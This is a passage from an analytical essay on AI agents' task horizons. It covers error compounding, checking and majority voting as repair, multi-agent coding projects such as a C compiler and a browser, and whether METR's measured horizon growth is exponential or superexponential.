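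The longer lists in the instructions accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B, though they added only 144 tokens. They accounted for about half of the effect on gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy dropped slightly even when the steps were independent sums, so putting many easy jobs into one request can be enough to cause mistakes.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This is good evidence that dividing a task can help, but in a real project that value would have to be established somehow. These were also small models doing arithmetic. Nobody has run the same comparison on real software projects, where the early hours of a long job may differ from a short job in many other ways.

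*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models as tool-using agents on four kinds of artificial task, systematically lengthening the tasks. A constant chance of failure per step described the results best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then collapsed.

The collapse is clear in the task closest to real agent work, in which models followed a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with four links, but succeeded 87% of the time with eight and 13% of the time with 16. Under a constant hazard, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with 16 links. The figures are noisy, though, and two smaller models did better with 16 links than with eight.

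Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The drop may be weaker evidence for that than it looks. If an agent rarely recovers from a mistake, more runs will already have gone wrong by the later steps, so accuracy will fall even if the hazard is constant.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also found a sharp drop in tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. Success rates usually held up or declined gently at first, then fell steeply. The length at which this happened differed greatly between the four settings. Compounding alone would not produce such a steep fall. If five independent tasks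 each succeed 80% of the time, the chance of completing all of them falls smoothly to 33%.

Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents forgetting their initial instructions and to bad plans for subtasks, which often came early and ruined the steps that followed. These planning errors are a problem for decomposition itself, since an agent that divides a long task has to make more such plans. But combining tasks also adds work, such as checking that finishing one job hasn't undone another, so part of the steep fall may come from the tasks being harder rather than from agents getting worse as they go on.

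The studies disagree about whether agents should keep less of their earlier work in context. Mittal found that success fell faster with task length when models saw a shortened record of their work, while Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped. The effect probably depends on what is removed. Dropping old wrong answers helps, unlike dropping a balance or an instruction that a later step needs, which does harm. Agents that pass work from one part to the next must also choose what to keep each time they write a summary.

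### As hard as the hardest part

Hilton's post gives a different reason why long tasks fail. Longer tasks have more parts, so they are more likely to contain an especially hard one. Hilton therefore treats a task's difficulty as that of its hardest part.

In the model, the task draws n_T random numbers, one for the difficulty of each part, and the agent draws n_M numbers from the same distribution. The agent succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Because any of the numbers is equally likely to be the largest,

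success = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

If n_T is proportional to task length, this is METR's curve with a slope β of exactly 1. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the slopes Hilton calculated are a little below 1, which he attributes to errors in the estimated task lengths. An agent succeeds on 9% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.1% under a constant hazard. Doubling n_M doubles the horizon, so exponential growth in the agent's ability again gives only exponential growth in the horizon.

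Hilton acknowledges that agents also fail at easier parts of a task, which his model leaves out, and Ord's constant hazard rate likewise ignores recovery from small errors. Ord replied that a more natural model would have an agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and need to pass each one. His original model and Hilton's, in which success depends almost entirely on the hardest challenge, would then be extreme cases. In METR's data on repeated attempts, an agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again, which suggests that reality lies some way from Ord's original model towards Hilton's.

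Hilton doesn't discuss decomposition, but the model clearly implies that dividing a task doesn't make success more likely. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system. Hundreds of tables are routine, but one uses an old, undocumented format. However the agent divides the job, one part contains that table. Dividing the task changes nothing if the agent's ability is the same throughout, and makes success slightly less likely if its luck varies from part to part. In the second case, if a task at the agent's 50% horizon is split into ten separate parts, each part succeeds with probability 10/11, and all ten succeed with probability 39%.

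Dividing a project can still help the agent see where to concentrate its effort. If the undocumented table makes up 1% of the work, ten attempts at it take only a tenth as much work as the whole project. In Hilton's model, ten times as many attempts lengthen the horizon at most tenfold, provided the agent can tell which attempt worked. That is a one-off gain unless agents can make more and more attempts at the hard parts as projects grow. Repeated attempts also don't help an agent that has no chance of reading the old format.

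## Checking and repair between the parts

Repeated attempts help an agent only if it can tell good work from bad. An agent that divides a project can test each part before building on it and redo the parts that fail, whereas an agent that does everything in one go may not discover a mistake until the end. This is the strongest reply to the argument that errors compound. How much longer the agent's tasks can get by dividing them depends on how many faulty parts pass the tests.

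### Retrying until a check passes

Suppose an agent gets a part right with probability p. A checker then accepts or rejects the part, and the agent tries again after every rejection. The checker wrongly rejects a share a of good parts and wrongly accepts a share m of faulty ones, which is its miss rate. On each attempt, a good part passes with probability p(1 − a) and a faulty part passes with probability (1 − p)m. The share of accepted parts that are good is therefore

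g = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)m)

If an agent gets only half its parts right, and its checker wrongly rejects 10% of good parts and has a miss rate of 1% (the share of bad parts it accepts), then g, the share of accepted parts that are good, is 0.45 / 0.455, or 98.9%. A task that needs 100 such parts to all be good then succeeds 33% of the time. With a miss rate of 0.1%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Without a checker, the agent would succeed about once in 10^30 attempts at the whole task. With either checker, the agent makes only about 2.2 attempts for each part that passes.

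Wrongly rejecting good parts also lowers the chance of success. If the checker with the 1% miss rate rejected half of all good parts, that chance would drop from 33% to 14%, because each needless retry can produce a faulty part that the checker misses.

The table gives the 50% horizon, in parts, for agents of different reliability:

| Parts the agent gets right | No checks | 1% miss rate | 0.1% miss rate |
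|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 63 | 620 |
| 90% | 7 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 99% | 69 | 6,200 | 62,000 |

For reliable agents, a checker with a 1% miss rate makes the horizon about 90 times longer. The horizon is still finite, because any long enough task will contain a faulty part that the checker missed. Learning to check work therefore gives a large one-off gain. If miss rates also halve at regular intervals, the horizon doubles one extra time per interval, so it grows exponentially at a faster rate.

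The formula also assumes that the agent can do every part at least occasionally. If it can't read the undocumented table in the hospital's records, p is zero for that part, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a faulty version accepted. With a 1% miss rate, this takes 100 attempts on average. The agent should give up much sooner. If it had a 50% chance of getting the part right, it would be rejected 20 times in a row only about five times in a million, so 20 straight rejections are good evidence that the plan needs to change.

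Checks have to cover the joins as well, since faults like the dental practice's time-zone mismatch appear only when the parts run together.

An agent can also use several checkers. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults and their misses are independent, only one fault in 10,000 gets past both. Each additional checker multiplies the horizon by a large factor, so the number of checkers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Engineers developed this idea for computers long before language models existed.

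### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could be more reliable than its components. In lectures that appeared in print in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, began with a simple design. Three copies of a machine do the same calculation, and a further component outputs whatever the majority of them produced. This component can also misfire, with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

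ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose ε is 1% and η is 10%. One vote reduces the error to 3.7%. A vote among three such results reduces it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it close to 1.03%. The error can't fall below 1%, because the last component misfires 1% of the time. A checker with a fixed miss rate has the same kind of limit. If ε is a sixth or more, the output after many rounds of voting is no better than a coin toss.

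This design also triples the number of components with every additional step in the calculation, so by von Neumann's estimate a 160-step calculation would need more components than there are electrons in the universe.

A better design avoids relying on any single component. Each signal travels along a bundle of many wires. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. After every operation, further components combine wires from random positions in the bundle and bring nearly all of them back into agreement. With components that misfire 0.5% of the time, von Neumann calculated these chances that an operation fails:

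| Wires per bundle | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in ten billion |
| 20,000 | 3 in ten billion billion |

The bundle size therefore needs to grow only roughly as fast as the logarithm of the number of operations. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann considered bundles of this size impractical with the technology of the time, but his result shows that repair can in principle correct errors faster than they accumulate.

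The design works only if components misfire less than about 1.07% of the time. At higher rates, no bundle is large enough to make the output reliable. Errors must also stay independent, so von Neumann shuffled the wires. Without shuffling, an error can return to the component that produced it and persist.

In later work on reliable computation, Gács (1986) pointed out that stored information decays too, so a machine has to maintain it actively. An agent on a long software project may likewise have to keep retesting finished parts.

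### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle to language models. They chose the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with many more.

The researchers used a separate model call for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. No call included the earlier history, so a long record could not cause errors.

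For each move, the system collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. Suppose each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. The winning answer is then right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For a model that gets 99% of moves right, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | 50% horizon | Average votes per move |
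|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 69 moves | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 6,800 moves | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 670,000 moves | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 67 million moves | 4.1 |

One more vote per move makes the horizon 99 times longer. For a task of s moves, the number of votes needed per move therefore grows only in proportion to ln s, and the total number of votes in proportion to s · ln s.

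Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and required a lead of three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about what the researchers found for short answers, the chance of a perfect run would have been 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move. The researchers estimated that the reasoning models with higher prices per token would have cost more even if they had made no mistakes, and that choosing the small model saved thousands of dollars.

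Dividing the task into single moves was essential. At 99% accuracy per move, reaching the same reliability would cost about 2.7 times as much if each call produced 100 moves. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much, because long answers would almost never match.

In the same calculation, the horizon would grow superexponentially if agents could double the number of votes per move every year. Going from one vote per move to two lengthens the horizon about 99-fold, from two to four about 9,800-fold, and from four to eight almost 100 million-fold, so each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. Agents would still have to make all the moves, so their total computing power would eventually limit them. If their computing power were proportional to the length of the task, as under the AI Futures Project's rule, the number of votes per move would be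 fixed. The horizon would then be finite, but ten votes per move would be enough for more than 10^19 moves.

A programmer could solve the puzzle in minutes by writing a short program, so it is a short task on METR's measure, and solving it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini had a very long task horizon. The researchers also supplied the strategy and decided that each step would be one move. Models suggest this strategy most often when nobody gives them one, so a model could perhaps have found it. But the experiment tested only whether models could carry out a division of the task that they were given, so premise 2 remains open.

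Meyerson and colleagues describe an early attempt to go further. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces and voted on how to combine them. The results on multiplying large numbers were promising, but multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to split it into parts.

### Mistakes that every voter makes

Voting removes errors that happen by chance. If the most common answer to a question is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. For example, if a model answers correctly 40% of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer wins 23% of the time when winning requires a lead of three votes, and only 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten.

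A few such questions are enough to limit the horizon. If the most common answer is wrong at one step in ten million, the 50% horizon is at most 6.9 million steps, however many votes the agent collects. Errors that all voters share limit the horizon in the same way as a checker's fixed miss rate.

Meyerson and colleagues found signs of this even in their very uniform task. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason. The model also got the same move wrong twice much more often than it would have if its errors were independent, especially when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, which made the remaining errors more independent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that rewording the question or using different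 models might help further.

Shared errors are probably much more common in ordinary work. If the dental practice's specification doesn't mention time zones, ten copies of one model may all assume local time. On METR's tasks, repeated attempts by the same agent usually have the same result, which suggests that many failures are shared and that voting would not correct them.

Voting is also harder when there are many correct answers. Two correct reminder services could have entirely different code, so the system can't just count identical answers. A model could judge which programs do the same thing, but it would have its own miss rate. For most software, it is better to run the program and see what happens.

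### A compiler and a browser

Several large software projects in early 2026 relied on running programs in this way. One was a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He gave 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared codebase and ran each in an endless loop. Each agent claimed a task, did it, merged the result and started again in a new session. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

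The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Earlier models in the Claude 4 series could barely produce a functional compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real-world project.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. He found that the checker had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic tests that stopped agents from merging such changes.

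When the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests, each could pick a different one. But building Linux was a single large test, so all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. Carlini solved this with new tests that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve that selection. By halving the suspect files with each further build, an agent could find one bad file among 1,000 in about ten builds. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another method.

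In this case, a person made the task easier to divide by building a better checker. Few projects start with a finished, trusted version of the product to compare against.

The compiler's programs run slower than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It can't build every project, and its own assembler and linker, which finish the translation, were still buggy. It also relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. When Carlini tried to fix such problems, new features and repairs often broke something else. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that design and judgement matter more once AI automates writing code.

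Hundreds of agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built a web browser in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first coordinated as equals through a shared file. They held on to tasks for too long, so 20 agents did only as much work as two or three. A later version of this scheme removed the delays, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes.

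The company did better with a hierarchy. Planning agents created tasks and could appoint further planners for particular areas, while workers each completed one task without looking at the whole project. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. The team had also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between pieces of work, but removed it because it slowed the work down and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. The agents still needed regular fresh starts to stop them drifting from the goal.

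The browser only partly worked. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes a garbled tab title, unstyled buttons on Google's home page and a huge plus sign near one of them. It also calls browser test suites a "cheat code" because they make a browser much easier to build. Both projects support the view that agents can complete months of work in pieces, but each is a single demonstration, and neither produced a compiler or browser that could replace an ordinary one.

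### Rebuilding programs against the original

*MirrorCode*, from METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, is a more systematic test. Agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code or using the internet. They can run the original as often as they like, read its documentation and test their own version on sample inputs. An agent solves a task only if its program produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that agents can't succeed by storing the expected answers.

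Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the best versions strictly failed, because they passed only 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. An agent worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, which cost $2,600.

According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 led the original results with 56%, and leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once and scored over 99% on another four. No agent solved the hardest programs.

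Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, although some models had probably seen the original code in training. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised.

MirrorCode is especially relevant to premise 3 because the original program is an almost perfect checker for any input the agent thinks to try. The failures suggest that good checks alone don't make horizons unbounded. An agent also has to think of the right inputs, find the cause of each mismatch and fix it without breaking something else. Larger budgets might help with some of these problems. Epoch AI later raised the limit for most tasks from one billion tokens to ten billion, and has described the benchmark as not fully solved.

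### Whether growth is already superexponential

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2026 that progress was already well into a superexponential regime on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Agents can write tests for such a task, measure their work against them, and keep improving it for a very long time. They still make bad decisions, but the tests usually reveal these mistakes before they do lasting damage. Different agents can also write separate tests, so that one poor set doesn't ruin the project.

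Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon on these tasks was between a month and several years, if agents had about the same budget as the people they replaced. He expected it to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. He expected the 90% horizon to be far shorter, probably hours or days.

He estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times the one on METR's tasks, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. He had earlier expected a factor of four. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, so a factor of 20 gives 240 hours, or about six working weeks.

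Greenblatt relied on his own experiments as well as the C compiler and early results from METR and Epoch AI. He gave agents two software projects that would take people three to 30 years of labour, and they did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to continue.

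This is good evidence that horizons on such tasks are long, but weaker evidence that their growth is accelerating. A 20-fold gap between two kinds of task could be a one-off gain from easy checking. Showing acceleration would require measuring horizons on these tasks at several dates. Greenblatt inferred acceleration mainly from how much agents had exceeded his expectations, and from the argument that an agent able to recover from all its mistakes has an unlimited horizon.

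Suppose his estimates are a year of work, or 2,000 hours, for the 50% horizon and two days, or 16 hours, for the 90% horizon. The 50% horizon is then 125 times the 90% horizon. On METR's curve, it is only about 13 times as long if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Success on easily checked tasks would therefore fall much more slowly with task length than on METR's curve, which is what effective repair should produce.

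But another possible reason is that, according to Greenblatt, success at the 50% horizon depends mostly on which task the agent gets rather than on luck within a task. Suppose agents can keep improving 55% of projects for as long as necessary, while the rest contain an obstacle they can't get past. Their 50% horizon would be unbounded, yet their 90% horizon could still be short. The 50% horizon would also have become unbounded suddenly, when the share of projects they could handle rose above half. A company that needs reliable results would benefit much less from these agents than their 50% horizon suggests.

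Greenblatt says agents have poor judgement in many fields, and he thinks it is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act. He says they also do worse when a task needs a clever idea, or when people can't build the software in small steps, as with programs that run many processes at once. On an AI research task that required improving something already well optimised, his agents made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue.

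Checking can also be too expensive. Testing a new way of training a large model may take a costly experiment, so an agent can't try thousands of versions. Greenblatt thinks performance drops most between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only their developers can readily check. Most AI research at companies falls outside the kind of work his claim covers.

Results from November 2026 fit this pattern. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference checks its own work poorly, and retrying won't help much if it accepts the first version.

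## What measured horizons show about the growth rate

METR's measurements are the best record of how fast task horizons grow, and growth has clearly sped up since about 2024. But a single switch to a faster exponential fits the measurements about as well as continuing acceleration does, and there is little evidence that growth sped up because agents got better at dividing tasks.

### A shrinking doubling time

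METR's first study found a doubling time of about seven months. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, the long-run figure stayed the same, but the figures for recent years fell:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
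| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the revised long-run figure still relies on its old estimates for them. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months across the old and new task suites.

The new tasks account for some of the change. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 then fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the original tasks and 107 to 161 days for the revised ones.

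But growth was faster in later years even on the original tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Superexponential growth would shorten doubling times in this way.

But an estimate for a single year depends on very few models. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes that November, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. Five days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes. Using it in place of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a doubling time of four and a half months.

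### One bend or a continuing curve

Suppose the best agents start with a horizon of 12 hours. The table compares an exponential with METR's doubling time of 131 days, a faster one with a doubling time of 89 days, and a superexponential curve whose first doubling takes 131 days and whose d is 0.9:

| | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 131 days | 83 hours | 570 hours | 3,900 hours |
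| Exponential, 89 days | 210 hours | 3,500 hours | 61,000 hours |
| Superexponential | 100 hours | 2,600 hours | 1.7 million hours |

The faster exponential stays ahead of the superexponential curve for more than two years. After one year, the superexponential curve is about a quarter above the slower exponential, a gap far too small to detect at the current precision. Cotra's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from no progress since Claude Opus 4.5 to more than three doublings in two and a half months.

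*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes the same point with METR's own results. It uses item response theory, a method from exam scoring that gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and compares four shapes for the rise in ability over time. An exponential, two curves that can accelerate and one that levels off all fit the revised data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. The exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years in mid-2032, the faster of the accelerating curves reaches it in late 2029, and the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The paper also tests a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the initial guess about that date.

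One of the accelerating curves could also represent slowing growth, but the data did not support slowing. So there is some evidence that growth is not already slowing, but little evidence to distinguish a steady exponential from acceleration.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first study, replied that METR has data back to 2019 and guessed that an exponential or a slightly accelerating curve would fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models and still could not tell which curve fit better. However, the full record has a visible kink that a single smooth curve fits poorly. The author thought two straight lines on a logarithmic chart, meeting around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, looked like a better fit than one, but did not test this. If that is right, horizons switched to a faster exponential in late 2024, and a smooth superexponential curve would be the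 wrong description even though it also bends upwards.

Forecasts are a fairer test than curves fitted afterwards. In a discussion of GPT-5's results (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), a commenter pointed out that AI 2027's superexponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon that August was 25 minutes. Kwa later gave METR's 80% figure for what he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, as 42 minutes. The curve's four hours is nearly six times as long. That counts against this curve, but a gentler superexponential one could still be right.

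Progress then outpaced a more cautious forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with low and high estimates of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. An estimate of the growth rate based on the latest surprise would have changed twice in six months.

Hilton's model of the hardest part is a theoretical reason to put little weight on a superexponential curve. AI Futures Project's reply covers only extremely long tasks, so it gives no reason to think the bend in 2024 was the start of a continuing acceleration.

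The blogger titotal also criticized the superexponential curve in AI 2027. With the forecast's median settings, and with the acceleration starting immediately, horizons would go from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks. In that time, models' success rate on 10,000-year tasks would rise from perhaps 40% to 80%. Chips, data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and the forecast already counts AI's help with research separately. Titotal therefore asked what could make models so much more reliable so quickly, and suspected that the forecasters had counted the same speed-up twice.

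The forecasters' answer is essentially premise 4, that an agent with a 1,000-year horizon has almost no new skills left to learn. This is consistent, but METR's data can't test it because nobody has measured agents on tasks anywhere near that long. Lifland also accepted that the number of settings they had to choose by judgement is a reason to distrust the forecast.

Measured horizons also depend on the people models are compared with. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the figure in its title, about 3.7 million years of full-time work, by using METR's human testers as the standard. Its author acknowledges that such figures depend heavily on how good the testers were, but says that assuming better testers only moves the date at which models match people from early to late 2026. The main conclusion is that horizons at a fixed success rate probably understate the speed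 of progress.

### What else could have caused the speed-up

If the kink came with o1, reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the cause, as Kokotajlo argued in 2025. Companies can scale it up very quickly while it uses only a small part of their computing power. Suppose it starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold. It would use all the training compute in less than four years, so its growth, and the boost to horizons, would have to slow before then.

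Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such problems. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

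Getting better at dividing long tasks would not obviously help agents more in programming and mathematics than in other fields. Larger gains in those two fields don't rule out decomposition, though, because divided work is also more reliable when it is easy to check.

Greenblatt had thought reinforcement learning might lift the 50% horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He estimated that progress that year was around 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

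In its first study, METR explained the growth by pointing to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness during tasks. Some of this overlaps with decomposition, since an agent that notices a mistake can redo that part. But greater reliability also lengthens horizons when agents do tasks without breaking them into parts.

AI's growing contribution to research is another possible cause, although METR says much of the redacted evidence in its assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. This cause can hardly explain a bend in 2024, when AI did much less of the research.

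Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes two ways progress could have sped up. AI may have increased the amount of research labour, or the same amount of research may now produce more progress, as happened when reinforcement learning began to work well. Someone who attributes less of the recent pace to AI labour has to attribute more of it to research becoming more productive. Davidson thinks both have probably contributed.

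The forecasters' argument for a d below 1 requires each doubling to take less effort because the tasks are longer. More productive research can also reduce the effort per doubling, but this doesn't support their argument if the reduction is the same at every task length. For example, a new training method might help an agent going from one minute to two as much as one going from one week to two.

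### Whether longer doublings are easier

METR's analysis assumes that every doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. It finds that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and elsewhere rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The resulting horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

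This is the most direct test of premise 4 so far, and the result goes against the forecasters. Doublings became easier for a while at two minutes, then harder again at 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling adds about the same difficulty, so d is about 1 if ability rises in proportion to effort.

The result also suggests that horizons have recently grown faster because agents' abilities improved faster, while the doublings got no easier. By METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Those four doublings took nearly six months each, even though about three of them fell in the flat stretch. The next two and a half, to Claude Opus 4.5, should have been harder but took less than four months each. More or better training would explain this much better than the argument from decomposition does.

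The estimate covers only the task lengths in METR's set, but Lifland expects the effect to become substantial somewhere between weeks and months. A flat stretch like the one between two and 30 minutes could also appear there. Horizons can grow quickly through such a stretch and then slow down, so fast growth at those lengths would not be enough to show a lasting acceleration.

A flat stretch also makes horizons hard to measure. Where tasks of very different lengths are about equally difficult, a small change in an agent's results changes its measured horizon a lot. This may partly explain why the estimates for GPT-4 fell so far when METR changed its tasks.

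Errors in the human task times could hide or create an effect of this kind. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither would change the doubling time much, because both shift old and new models together.

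ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the measured doubling time. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to those for easier tasks. Suppose these professionals were 10% faster with each doubling of task length. Each measured doubling would then correspond to a 2.2-fold increase for a person of constant skill, and the true doubling time would be about 114 days instead of 131. Growth would still be exponential unless the difference in skill became larger with each doubling. METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler asked for it.

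### What forecasts owe to d

In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a METR research note from February 2026, Kwa points out that changing d alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that task horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate d precisely, and thinks forecasters could get much tighter estimates by directly measuring how much AI speeds up people's work.

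Kwa assumes that in early 2026 algorithms were becoming five times as efficient every year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold. Effective compute would then grow 13-fold a year, and a horizon that doubles every 131 days would need about 2.5 times as much effective compute for each doubling. To find d, a forecaster would need an equally good figure for earlier doublings, but Kwa names the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties in such forecasts. If algorithms were improving eightfold a year instead, each doubling would need about three times as much effective compute.

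His own model doesn't use horizons. It has eight parameters instead of 33, and the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He deliberately leaves out superexponential growth in capability, and AI never does all of the research in the model. The median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032.

Rejecting superexponential horizons therefore doesn't imply that AI research will take decades to automate. In Kwa's model, the dates depend mainly on how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much additional effective compute it takes to automate the next share of the work. He regards his parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact year.

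### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

METR's task set has been running out of tasks that the best models fail. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31, and METR estimated how long the others would take. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

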